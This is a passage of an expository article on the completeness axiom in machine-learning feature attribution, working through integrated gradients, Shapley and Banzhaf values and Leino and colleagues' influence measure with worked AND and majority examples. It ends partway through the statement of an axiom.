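# The completeness axiom for feature attribution, and whether influence measures must satisfy it

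## Attribution, influence and completeness: definitions and a worked example

Feature attribution methods try to explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. A trained model takes in a list of features, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a credit application, and returns a number. An attribution method gives each feature a score for its part in that number. Under the completeness axiom, which many researchers impose, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output at the given input and its output at some reference input. Several of the best-known methods satisfy the axiom by construction.

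Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) objected to the completeness axiom in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They proposed scores that measure how sensitive an output is to a feature, or to a neuron inside the network, and saw no clear reason why such scores should add up to the change in output. They also noted that in the theory of voting power, one established index satisfies the axiom and another does not. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what a score is supposed to measure.

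### Scores, gradients and baselines

A model $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and outputs a single number $f(x)$, for example an image network's score for the label "cat". A feature score for this prediction is a list of real numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, where $\phi_i$ is positive if feature $i$ raises the output and negative if it lowers it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the aim as distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the features.

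Attribution is easy for a linear model because the output is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a feature value, and people who debug such models look at those terms. A deep network has no such coefficients. Its nearest equivalent is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives $\partial f / \partial x_i$, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call gradients a natural analogue of a linear model's coefficients. Unlike those coefficients, however, a network's gradient varies from one input to the next.

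Dividing up credit also requires a baseline, $x'$, the reference input against which a method explains the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by how people assign blame. Someone who blames an outcome on a cause implicitly compares it with what would have happened without that cause, and the baseline represents the cause's absence. For an object-recognition network, they suggest a black image.

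The user chooses the baseline, and this choice can change the scores completely. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, tell users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they use an image of all zeros because the background is zero. For DNA sequences, they use the background frequencies of the four letters or average the results over many shuffles of the original sequence.

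Sarpong and Commey give a small example of how much attributions can depend on the baseline, even when the model and the prediction stay the same. Let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input $(1,1)$, so the output is 1. With the baseline $(0,0)$, both features have changed, and the standard methods give each of them 1/2. With the baseline $(1,0)$, only the second feature has changed, and the methods give it the full 1.

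### Completeness and its other names

The output change is the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Completeness requires the scores to sum to it:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The word "completeness" comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who proved that their method, integrated gradients, satisfies the equation. The same equation, or one very close to it, appears under other names in work with quite different starting points. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) treats completeness, summation to delta and efficiency as three names for one property.

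"Efficiency" is the game theorists' term, used for the Shapley value, which is defined below. "Summation-to-delta" comes from DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues. DeepLIFT runs the reference input through the network and records the activation of every neuron. It then compares these with the activations on the actual input, and divides the difference in the output, called "delta", among the differences in the inputs.

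*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduces SHAP, calls its version of completeness local accuracy. The paper treats an explanation as a small model that starts from a constant $\phi_0$ and adds a number $\phi_i$ for every feature present. Local accuracy requires this small model to reproduce $f(x)$ when all the features are present. The constant is the expected prediction $E[f(z)]$, the best guess without knowing any of the features, so an average output replaces the output at a single baseline.

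In layer-wise relevance propagation, completeness is called conservation. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, assign the output neuron a "relevance" equal to $f(x)$ and pass it backwards through the network, keeping the total the same at every layer. The pixel scores therefore sum to $f(x)$. Their classifiers give positive outputs when the object is present and negative ones when it is absent, so the natural reference is a point $x_0$ of maximal uncertainty, where $f(x_0) = 0$. With this reference, the sum also equals $f(x) - f(x_0)$, as in the earlier equation.

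| Name | Where it belongs | What the scores sum to |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Integrated gradients | $f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Efficiency | Shapley value | Worth of the full coalition minus worth of the empty one |
| Local accuracy | SHAP | $f(x) - E[f(z)]$ |
| Summation-to-delta | DeepLIFT | $f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Conservation | Layer-wise relevance propagation | $f(x)$, with a reference output of 0 |

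The axiom doesn't determine the scores, because it is only one equation in $d$ unknowns. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately bad method for a linear classifier, which gives every feature a share of $f(x)$ in proportion to the absolute size of its term. The shares add up to $f(x)$, but they all have the same sign as the prediction. When the classifier predicts "cat", even a feature that counts against "cat" therefore receives credit for it. Completeness can rule out a list of scores, but selecting one requires other axioms.

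### Attribution and influence

Leino and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature score, attribution and influence. An attribution is the amount of some quantity that a method credits to a feature or neuron. An influence is the sensitivity of that quantity to the feature or neuron. They class integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation as attribution measures, and plain gradients and their own measure as influence measures.

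Their own measure, for an input feature, is an average of the gradient:

$$\chi_i(f, P) = \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\, P(x)\, dx.$$

Here $P$, the distribution of interest, is a probability distribution over the inputs on which the user wants to know the model's behaviour. If $P$ puts all its weight on one image, the influence is the gradient at that image. If $P$ covers all images of cats, the influence is the average gradient over those images. The formula has no baseline, although a user can introduce one through the choice of $P$.

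Ancona and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. "Global" methods describe the marginal effect of a feature relative to a baseline, and "local" methods describe the effect of infinitesimal perturbations of the input. They call both attribution methods, which is a loose use of the term. Their example is a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, whose gradient is $(1.05,\ 10)$.

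Suppose the person now puts 10,000 dollars into the first investment and 100 into the second, and let the baseline be no investment. The first investment accounts for 10,500 dollars of the final capital and the second for 1,000. These amounts are the attributions, and they sum to the output change of 11,500 dollars. The attributions show that most of the final capital came from the first investment, but someone deciding where to put one more dollar should look at the gradient, which is larger for the second.

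The two kinds of score also differ in their units. An attribution has the units of the output, in this case future dollars. A gradient has the units of output per unit of input, in this case future dollars per dollar invested. If the person records the first investment in thousands of dollars instead, its attribution stays at 10,500, but its gradient rises from 1.05 to 1,050. The sum of the two gradients rises from 11.05 to 1,060, although the model's predictions stay the same. In a model whose features include a weight in kilograms and a height in metres, the gradients have different units, so they cannot be added.

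The sum of raw gradients and the output change are therefore, in general, different kinds of quantity. Multiplying each gradient by the change in its feature, $x_i - x_i'$, converts it to the units of the output. Shrikumar and colleagues convert in the other direction, dividing a feature's contribution by the feature's change to get what they call a multiplier, an analogue of the partial derivative over a finite step. Integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the change in the feature. The worked example below shows that including this factor does not settle the whole dispute.

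### Cooperative games and two ways to average

The rest of the vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups of players create value together and how they might divide it. A cooperative game consists of a set of players $N = \{1, \dots, d\}$ and a function $v$ that assigns a worth $v(S)$ to every coalition $S$ (any subset of the players, including the empty set).

A prediction can be treated as a game in which the features are the players. The simplest way to set the worth of a coalition $S$ is to give the features in $S$ their actual values, leave all the others at the baseline, and run the model. The empty coalition is then worth $f(x')$ and the full coalition $f(x)$. Absence can also be defined in other ways. SHAP, for example, uses the expected output given the features in $S$. Sarpong and Commey stress that these definitions give different scores when features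 are correlated.

The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not yet contain $i$ is the change in worth when $i$ joins:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

A player has one marginal contribution for each coalition of the others, $2^{d-1}$ of them altogether. To get a single score one has to average them, and the two classical values do this with different weights. The Shapley value is

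$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. The weight is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when all the players join one at a time in a random order, so the Shapley value is a player's average marginal contribution over all orders of joining. The Banzhaf value is

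$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

the plain average, with equal weight on every coalition of the other players.

The Shapley value is efficient because it averages each player's marginal contribution over all orders of joining. In any one order, the worth changes step by step from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(N)$, and each step is one player's marginal contribution, so the contributions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Since this holds for every order, it also holds for the average. The Banzhaf value averages each player's marginal contributions separately over coalitions, rather than along shared orders of joining, so the players' values need not add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

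The Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ only when there are at least three players, which here are features. With two players, both formulas put weight 1/2 on the empty coalition and 1/2 on the other player. With three, player 1 can join four coalitions: the empty one, player 2 alone, player 3 alone, and both. The Shapley weights on these are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, while the Banzhaf weights are all 1/4.

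### AND and majority

Take a model with three features, the baseline $(0,0,0)$ and the input $(1,1,1)$. Each feature is off at the baseline and on at the input. Consider two functions that such a model might have learned. Three-input AND is

$$f_{\text{AND}}(x) = x_1 x_2 x_3,$$

and three-input majority is

$$f_{\text{maj}}(x) = x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_3 + x_2 x_3 - 2 x_1 x_2 x_3.$$

On inputs made of zeros and ones, AND gives 1 only if all three features are on, and majority gives 1 if at least two are. When all three features are on, the three products in the majority formula sum to 3, so the last term subtracts 2 to bring the output back to 1. The formulas vary smoothly between zero and one, so they have gradients.

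| Features on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For each function, a complete method must assign the features scores that sum to this change of 1.

For AND, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 x_3$, which equals 1 at the input. The other two features play the same role, so the gradient is $(1,1,1)$ and its entries sum to 3. For majority, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 + x_3 - 2 x_2 x_3$, which equals $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ at the input. By the same symmetry, the gradient is $(0,0,0)$ and its entries sum to 0. The true output change is 1 for both functions, so the sum is three times too large for AND and too small by 1 for majority.

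Units cannot explain this, because every feature changes by exactly 1 between baseline and input. Multiplying each derivative by the change in its feature converts it to an amount of output but leaves the number the same. This product of gradient and input is also used as an attribution method, which Sarpong and Commey list as complete only for linear models. That is slightly too strict, since by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions the method is also complete for any differentiable function whose output scales in proportion when all the features scale together. AND does not meet this condition. Its output grows as the cube of the scale, so doubling all three features multiplies the output by eight, and by the same theorem the products sum to three times the output.

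The small size of a derivative's steps isn't the problem either, because both functions are linear in each feature when the other two are fixed. The derivative therefore equals the full effect of switching a feature from 0 to 1, and at the input $(1,1,1)$ this is the feature's marginal contribution to the coalition of the other two. Ancona and colleagues use a benchmark they call Occlusion-1, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in the output. It uses no gradient and has the right units, but on this example it gives the same scores, 1 for every feature of AND and 0 for every feature of majority.

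All of these numbers are correct. With AND, switching off any one feature lowers the output by 1. This can be true of all three features at once because their effects are not shares of a fixed total. With majority, switching off any one feature leaves the output unchanged as long as the other two are on. If the third feature is off, the output is still 1, but the gradient at $(1,1,0)$ is $(1,1,0)$, because switching off either of the remaining features would now lower the output.

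The three features together did affect the output for majority, even though each scores zero, because the output rose from 0 to 1 and only those features changed. A list of zeros is no use for dividing an output change of 1 among the features, and a list that adds up to 3 is not much more useful. Both lists do correctly show whether changing one feature could overturn the prediction. Is a measure defective if its scores don't sum to the output change, or is it correctly measuring something else?

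## Why attribution methods were designed to be complete

Completeness came to machine learning from the economics of cost sharing, where the scores are payments. Several agents each demand some amount of a good, a cost function gives the total cost of meeting the demands, and a sharing rule sets what each agent pays. The payments must add up to the total cost so that the agents neither underpay nor overpay for the good. Economists call this requirement budget balance.

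Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, applied the requirement to explanations. They asked how much of a change in a function's value is due to the change in each of its variables, and required these amounts to add up to the total change. They called this condition completeness, six years before Sundararajan and colleagues made the term familiar in machine learning.

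Their running example is a firm that buys a good abroad. Its expenditure is $e = a\,p\,c$, where $a$ is the amount, $p$ the price per unit in the foreign currency and $c$ the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, $a$ rises from 4 to 5, $p$ from 1 to 12 and $c$ from 1 to 1.5, so expenditure rises from 4 to 90. The firm wants to divide the increase of 86 among the manufacturing department, which determines the amount, the procurement department, which negotiates the price, and the exchange rate, which neither department controls.

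For small changes, the firm could multiply the change in each variable by the partial derivative at the final values. Here, though, the products are 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate, which total 130.5, about one and a half times the actual increase. Derivatives at the initial values give products of 1, 44 and 2, which total only 47, less than the actual increase. According to Sun and Sundararajan, no systematic choice of a single point at which to take the derivatives solves the problem in general.

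Averaging the derivatives over the whole change solves it. In a method that goes back to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley (1974), all the variables move from their initial to their final values together and at constant speed. Each variable's share is its total change times its average derivative along the way. The shares are about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is the Aumann–Shapley method applied to a deep network. The baseline takes the place of the initial values and the input takes the place of the final ones. The score of feature $i$ is

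$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the feature's partial derivative along this line.

The proof of completeness takes a few lines. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at the fraction $\alpha$ of the way. By the chain rule,

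$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr).$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. On the right side, each term becomes the score of one feature. Therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Each small step along the line changes the output slightly, the gradient divides that change among the features, and these shares add up to the total change in output.

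Sundararajan and colleagues state the result for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, which covers networks made of the usual components. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out an exception, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$. The two features are equal at every point on the line from the baseline to the input, so the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on it. Integrated gradients therefore gives no scores, although the output changes by 1.

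For three-input AND and three-input majority, the line runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha, \alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 x_3 = \alpha^2$ for AND and $x_2 + x_3 - 2x_2x_3 = 2\alpha - 2\alpha^2$ for majority. Each feature changes by 1, so the scores of the first feature are

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_0^1 (2\alpha - 2\alpha^2)\, d\alpha = 1 - \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

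By symmetry, the other two features also score 1/3, and both lists of scores sum to the output change of 1. The derivative for AND increases along the whole line to the input. The derivative for majority is largest halfway along the line and zero at both ends, so the gradient at the input reflects none of the change.

AND and majority now have identical scores, even though switching off one feature at the input changes the output of AND but not that of majority. Any other complete method that treats interchangeable features alike would also give each feature one third, both for these functions and for any other function that is symmetric in its three features and goes from 0 to 1. The three scores must be equal and sum to 1, regardless of the function's values in between.

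### Saturation and Sensitivity(a)

Sundararajan and colleagues started from two axioms they call fundamental, sensitivity and implementation invariance, rather than from completeness. Implementation invariance requires two networks with the same output for every input to receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation produce attributions that sum to the right total, but they violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that compute the same function of two features but receive different attributions under each method.

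The sensitivity axiom is called Sensitivity(a). It applies when the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the outputs differ too, and it requires that feature's score to be non-zero. Plain gradients violate it. Take the one-feature network

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is a standard component of neural networks. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from then on, which is what researchers mean by saturation. With the baseline 0 and the input 2, the output changes by 1, and the feature must be responsible because there is no other. Yet the gradient at the input is 0. Integrated gradients gives the right answer because half of its path lies on the slope: the average derivative is 1/2, the feature changes by 2, and the score is 1.

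"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues that completeness implies Sensitivity(a) and strengthens it. If the input and baseline differ in only one feature but produce different outputs, that feature must receive the whole difference, so its attribution isn't zero.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the argument assumes unchanged features score zero. Integrated gradients guarantees this through the factor $x_i - x_i'$, but completeness alone does not. For example, a rule that always credits the entire output change to the last feature in the list is complete, but it violates Sensitivity(a) whenever the feature that changed is not the last one.

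Sensitivity(a) does not require completeness either. Sarpong and Commey name raw gradients as a method that satisfies Sensitivity(a) without completeness, but the saturated function above shows that raw gradients satisfy neither. Occlusion-1, the benchmark that resets one feature at a time and records the drop in the output, is a better example. If it resets features to their baseline values and only one feature differs from the baseline, resetting that feature recovers the baseline input, so the feature's score equals the output change. Occlusion-1 therefore satisfies Sensitivity(a) for every function, but it is not complete, since its scores sum to 3 for AND and to 0 for majority. Saturation is a good reason to look beyond the gradient at a single point, but a method can do that without being complete.

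### What the size of a score means

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the axiom more directly, by saying that it gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. If the scores are complete, a score of 0.2 means that the feature contributed 0.2 to the output change, and a negative score means that it lowered the output.

Completeness matters most when people use attributions as quantities. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features, where a customer might ask how much of the premium comes from each feature. They also compute attributions for a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contribute 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contribute −3%. The features of single atoms must then contribute the remaining 57%, because the attributions add up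 to a known total.

Attribution scores must satisfy completeness to be read as percentages of a total, but without it they can still be read as amounts of output, with a clear size and sign. For example, an Occlusion-1 score of 0.2 means that the output falls by 0.2 when that feature alone returns to its baseline value.

Completeness also allows individual scores to be large, as long as they cancel out. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much this happens in three image classifiers. They split the path from baseline to image where the output had covered 90% of its total change, and computed integrated gradients separately on the two parts. By completeness, the scores from each part must sum to the output change over that part, so the scores from the second part sum to only 10% of the total change.

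In the second, saturated part of the integrated-gradients path, the output hardly changes, so the pixel scores have a small sum. The individual scores can still be large, because the gradients of individual pixels remain well above or below zero and their contributions largely cancel. Averaged over 2,500 images, the scores from this part, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares, were 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those from the first part, where the output rose, depending on the network. The full integrated-gradients scores also resembled those from the saturated part more closely than those from the first part.

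Miglani and colleagues then removed pixels in order of their scores, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the difference between the resulting drops in output. By this measure, the scores from the first part ranked the pixels better than the full scores for all three networks, even though the first-part scores add up to only 90% of the output change. The test is imperfect, because an image with missing pixels may be unlike anything in the training data. Still, a correct total is weak evidence that the individual pixel scores are useful.

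### The quantity to be explained

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, treat completeness, which is called efficiency in the Shapley literature, as the most important axiom. They doubt that the standard axioms for the Shapley value do much to justify using it to explain models. They make an exception for efficiency, in a section headed "Efficiency is all you need", because it ties the scores to the quantity the user wants to explain.

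The procedure begins with a quantity to explain, such as a prediction or the variance of a model's output. The user then picks a worth function whose value for the full set of features equals that quantity, and a rule for dividing it among the features. Without efficiency, the requirement that the scores sum to the quantity, a user explaining a prediction of 0.9 might receive scores with no evident connection to 0.9.

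Il Idrissi and colleagues also show that many different rules satisfy efficiency. Each rule in one large family of these, the Weber set, adds the features in a random order and gives each feature its average marginal contribution. The orders can have any probabilities, and the Shapley value makes them all equally likely. Another rule in the family always uses the order 1, 2, 3. It scores AND as $(0,0,1)$, because the third feature completes the set, and majority as $(0,1,0)$, because the second feature creates the majority.

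Another family, the Harsanyi set, starts from the dividend of each group of features, which is what the group adds beyond its smaller subgroups. In majority, every pair has a dividend of 1 and the trio has a dividend of −2, the same as the coefficients in the function's formula. A rule in this family may split each dividend among the group's members in any proportions. Equal splitting gives the Shapley value, which for the first feature is $1/2 + 1/2 - 2/3 = 1/3$.

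The choice among efficient rules can matter in practice. The paper divides the output variance of a model $f = X_1 + X_2$ among $X_1$, $X_2$ and a third feature $X_3$, which the model ignores but which has correlation $\rho$ with $X_1$. The Shapley value gives $X_3$ a share of $\rho^2/4$, which is 16% when $\rho = 0.8$. Another rule, proportional marginal effects, gives it nothing. Both rules distribute exactly 100% of the variance, so a user who wants to avoid crediting an unused feature can't use efficiency to choose between them.

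The defence of completeness assumes that there is a quantity to divide among the features. It is sound when there is one, but a person who asks how the output would respond to a change in one feature is not asking to divide anything.

### Checking the sum

Completeness also lets developers check the computation. A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points on the line, and the result is inaccurate if $m$ is too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, whose output is highly nonlinear. They advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with the output change and add points if the two don't closely match.

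With the formula in their paper, which evaluates the gradient at the end of each step, the sums for the two example functions are

$$\text{AND: } 1 + \frac{3}{2m} + \frac{1}{2m^2}, \qquad \text{majority: } 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}.$$

With 20 points, the scores sum to about 1.076 for AND and 0.9975 for majority. The error for AND exceeds the 5% standard, and the developer needs at least 31 points to meet it.

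A matching sum does not prove that the scores are accurate, because errors can cancel. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$, with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$. The output change is 0 and the exact scores are $(1, -1)$. The formula with a single point gives $(2, -2)$, which is twice the correct size but still sums to 0. The check is also useful only for methods whose exact scores are complete, so it gives no reason to think that another kind of score is wrong because it doesn't add up.

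In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) modify integrated gradients so that credit can pass from a feature to its causes. If one gene regulates another and the model uses only the second, the first can still receive part of the credit. This violates the dummy axiom, which gives a score of zero to any feature that the model does not use. They accept this violation but keep completeness, and prove that it holds for any causal graph.

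The completeness delta for a prediction is the sum of the scores minus the output change. The error is the sum of the absolute deltas over many predictions, divided by the sum of the absolute output changes. Dividing separately for each prediction would give extreme values whenever an output change was close to zero. On synthetic data with 100 steps, the error was between 0.14% and 0.20% for the causal method and below one part in ten million for ordinary integrated gradients. The model in this test was linear, so its gradient was the same at every point of the path and the ordinary method had almost nothing to approximate. The causal method must also estimate how each feature moves along the path. Its error roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled, as expected for a numerical error of this kind.

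Michiels and colleagues argue that a larger delta does not mean worse attributions, and their results support this. They compared both methods with the true causal effect of setting each feature to its input value. For features with no causes of their own, the causal method ranked the effects almost perfectly, while ordinary integrated gradients ranked them much less accurately despite its far smaller delta. They compared rankings rather than amounts because, as they note, a causal effect need not satisfy completeness.

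### What the uniqueness theorems assume

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that a short list of axioms leaves hardly any alternative to integrated gradients. Their argument concerns path methods, which may follow any route $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\, dt.$$

Every path method is complete, because the proof for the straight line depends only on the path's endpoints. A path may change one feature at a time, as in the previous example, where the features change in the fixed order 1, 2, 3.

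Citing a theorem on cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004, the paper claims that path methods are the only ones to satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, dummy and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. The paper also claims that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values.

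Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first claim is false as stated. In cost sharing, a higher demand never lowers the total cost, and no agent receives a negative bill. Friedman's theorem relies on both facts. A network's output can fall as a feature's value rises, and attributions can be negative, so the theorem does not apply to feature attribution.

Their counterexample uses $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,0)$. The path goes from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, then to $(1,1)$, and finally to $(1,0)$. The output stays at 0 on the first leg. On the second, only $x_1$ moves and the output rises to 1, so $x_1$ receives 1. On the third, only $x_2$ moves and the output falls back to 0, so $x_2$ receives −1. The scores $(1, -1)$ sum to the output change of 0, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But Friedman's theorem covers only averages of monotone paths,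 on which each feature moves in only one direction, and no such average could produce a negative score here.

The same detour violates Sensitivity(a). For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2)$, the output stays at 0 until the last leg, where it rises to 1 as $x_2$ returns to 0. The scores are $(0, 1)$, so the whole change is attributed to $x_2$, which has the same value in the baseline and the input.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values to their input values, then no feature may have a negative score. The methods that satisfy the expanded set of axioms are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. There are many such methods, including the Shapley value, which averages over all the paths that change one feature at a time.

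Requiring equal treatment of interchangeable features does not decide between the Shapley value and integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues concede this, using the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller feature, so integrated gradients gives it the full output change of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the minimum rises only when the second feature changes, and each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

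Singling out integrated gradients requires further assumptions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several theorems showing which assumptions suffice. The main ones that assume completeness are as follows.

| What the axioms single out | Assumptions besides completeness | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of monotone path methods | Linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Lundstrom and colleagues |
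| Integrated gradients | Linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | Lundstrom and Razaviyayn |
| Integrated gradients | Linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Lundstrom and Razaviyayn |
| The Aumann–Shapley method, for sums of multilinear and one-variable functions only | Dummy, additivity, conditional non-negativity, affine scale invariance, anonymity | Sun and Sundararajan |

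Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units or zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the scores. Proportionality and symmetric monotonicity are fairness conditions from the cost-sharing literature. The last row of the table covers AND and majority because both are linear in each feature when the others are fixed. For such functions, the Shapley value is an integral along the diagonal, so it agrees with integrated gradients and also gives thirds.

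None of these theorems is an argument for completeness, because each assumes it. In the first theorem of the table, completeness is the only axiom that excludes Occlusion-1 with resets to the baseline. That method satisfies linearity, dummy, implementation invariance and non-decreasing positivity, and it treats interchangeable features alike. If someone has no reason to want completeness, the theorem gives them no reason to prefer attributions of one third to Occlusion-1's attributions of one for AND or zero for majority.

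### Necessary but not sufficient

Completeness allows even a rule that credits the whole change in output to the last feature. It also doesn't determine the size of that change, which depends on the baseline the user chooses. If the baseline for majority at the input $(1,1,1)$ is $(1,1,0)$ instead of $(0,0,0)$, two features are already on, so the output is 1 at both points and there is no change to divide. Integrated gradients then gives every feature zero, as does the gradient at the input. Completeness ruled out those attributions when the baseline was $(0,0,0)$, because the output changed from 0 to 1.

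A poor baseline can also go unnoticed, since the scores will sum correctly whatever the baseline is. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is near zero, so that users can read the scores as shares of the prediction, but they warn that this isn't enough. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope imperceptibly until the network's output for "elephant" was zero. If this picture were the baseline for explaining a picture of an elephant, the scores would also reflect artefacts from the baseline.

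Lundstrom and colleagues note a problem with using the customary black image as the baseline. The factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for every black pixel, so if a network recognises a blackbird by its black feathers, the feathers get no credit and the other pixels' scores add up to the full total. Some researchers therefore average over several baselines, and the scores then sum to the output at the input minus the average output at the baselines.

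Defenders of completeness can accept all of these examples and reply that the axiom is necessary for a good attribution but was never meant to be sufficient. Their papers are consistent with this reply. Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting", and they rely on other axioms to narrow the choice of methods. Il Idrissi and colleagues put efficiency above the other axioms but leave users to choose among efficient rules.

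Absurd methods can be complete, but that doesn't show that completeness is unnecessary, because a necessary condition doesn't have to exclude every bad method. Whether completeness is necessary depends on the use. The case for it is strongest when there is a total to divide, such as the firm's expenditure or the insurance premium. Sundararajan and colleagues call it clearly desirable when the network's score is used as a number, "and not just to pick the top label". They give no reason why attributions should add up for a user who wants to know which single feature could overturn that label.

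## Influence measures derived without completeness

Leino and colleagues designed their influence measure for users who want to know how a model's output responds to its features, rather than how to divide a total among them. They justify the measure with a short list of axioms and a uniqueness theorem, as defenders of integrated gradients do, but their axioms do not include completeness.

### The quantity and the distribution of interest

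The quantity of interest, $f$, is the number whose sensitivity the user wants to measure. It could be an image network's score for "sports car", or that score minus the score for "convertible". If it is the difference, a feature that raises both scores equally has no influence, so the influences show which features raise one score relative to the other.

The influence $\chi_i(f, P)$ of feature $i$ is the partial derivative of $f$ averaged over the distribution of interest, $P$. When $P$ covers a class of photographs, the influences describe what the network has learned about that class instead of explaining one prediction.

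The same average, taken for a hidden neuron instead of a feature, gives internal influence.

### Three axioms and a short proof

Linear agreement requires the influence of a feature on a linear model to be its coefficient. If $f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j x_j$, then

$$\chi_i(f, P) = \alpha_i$$

for every $P$. The reason is that raising the feature by one unit changes the output by exactly $\alpha_i$.

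Distributional marginality applies to two functions that have the same partial derivative with respect to feature $i$ at every input that $P$ can produce. The feature must then have the same influence on both:

$$P\!\left(\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_i}\right) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \chi_i(f_1, P) = \chi_i(f_2, P).$$

Leino and colleagues adapted this axiom from Peyton Young's marginality principle in game theory, under which a player's value depends only on their own marginal contributions. Their version is weaker because it ignores inputs outside the distribution.

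Distribution linearity concerns mixtures. If $P$ mixes distributions $P_a$ with weights $w(a)$, the influence under $P$ must be the same mixture of the influences under each $P_a$:

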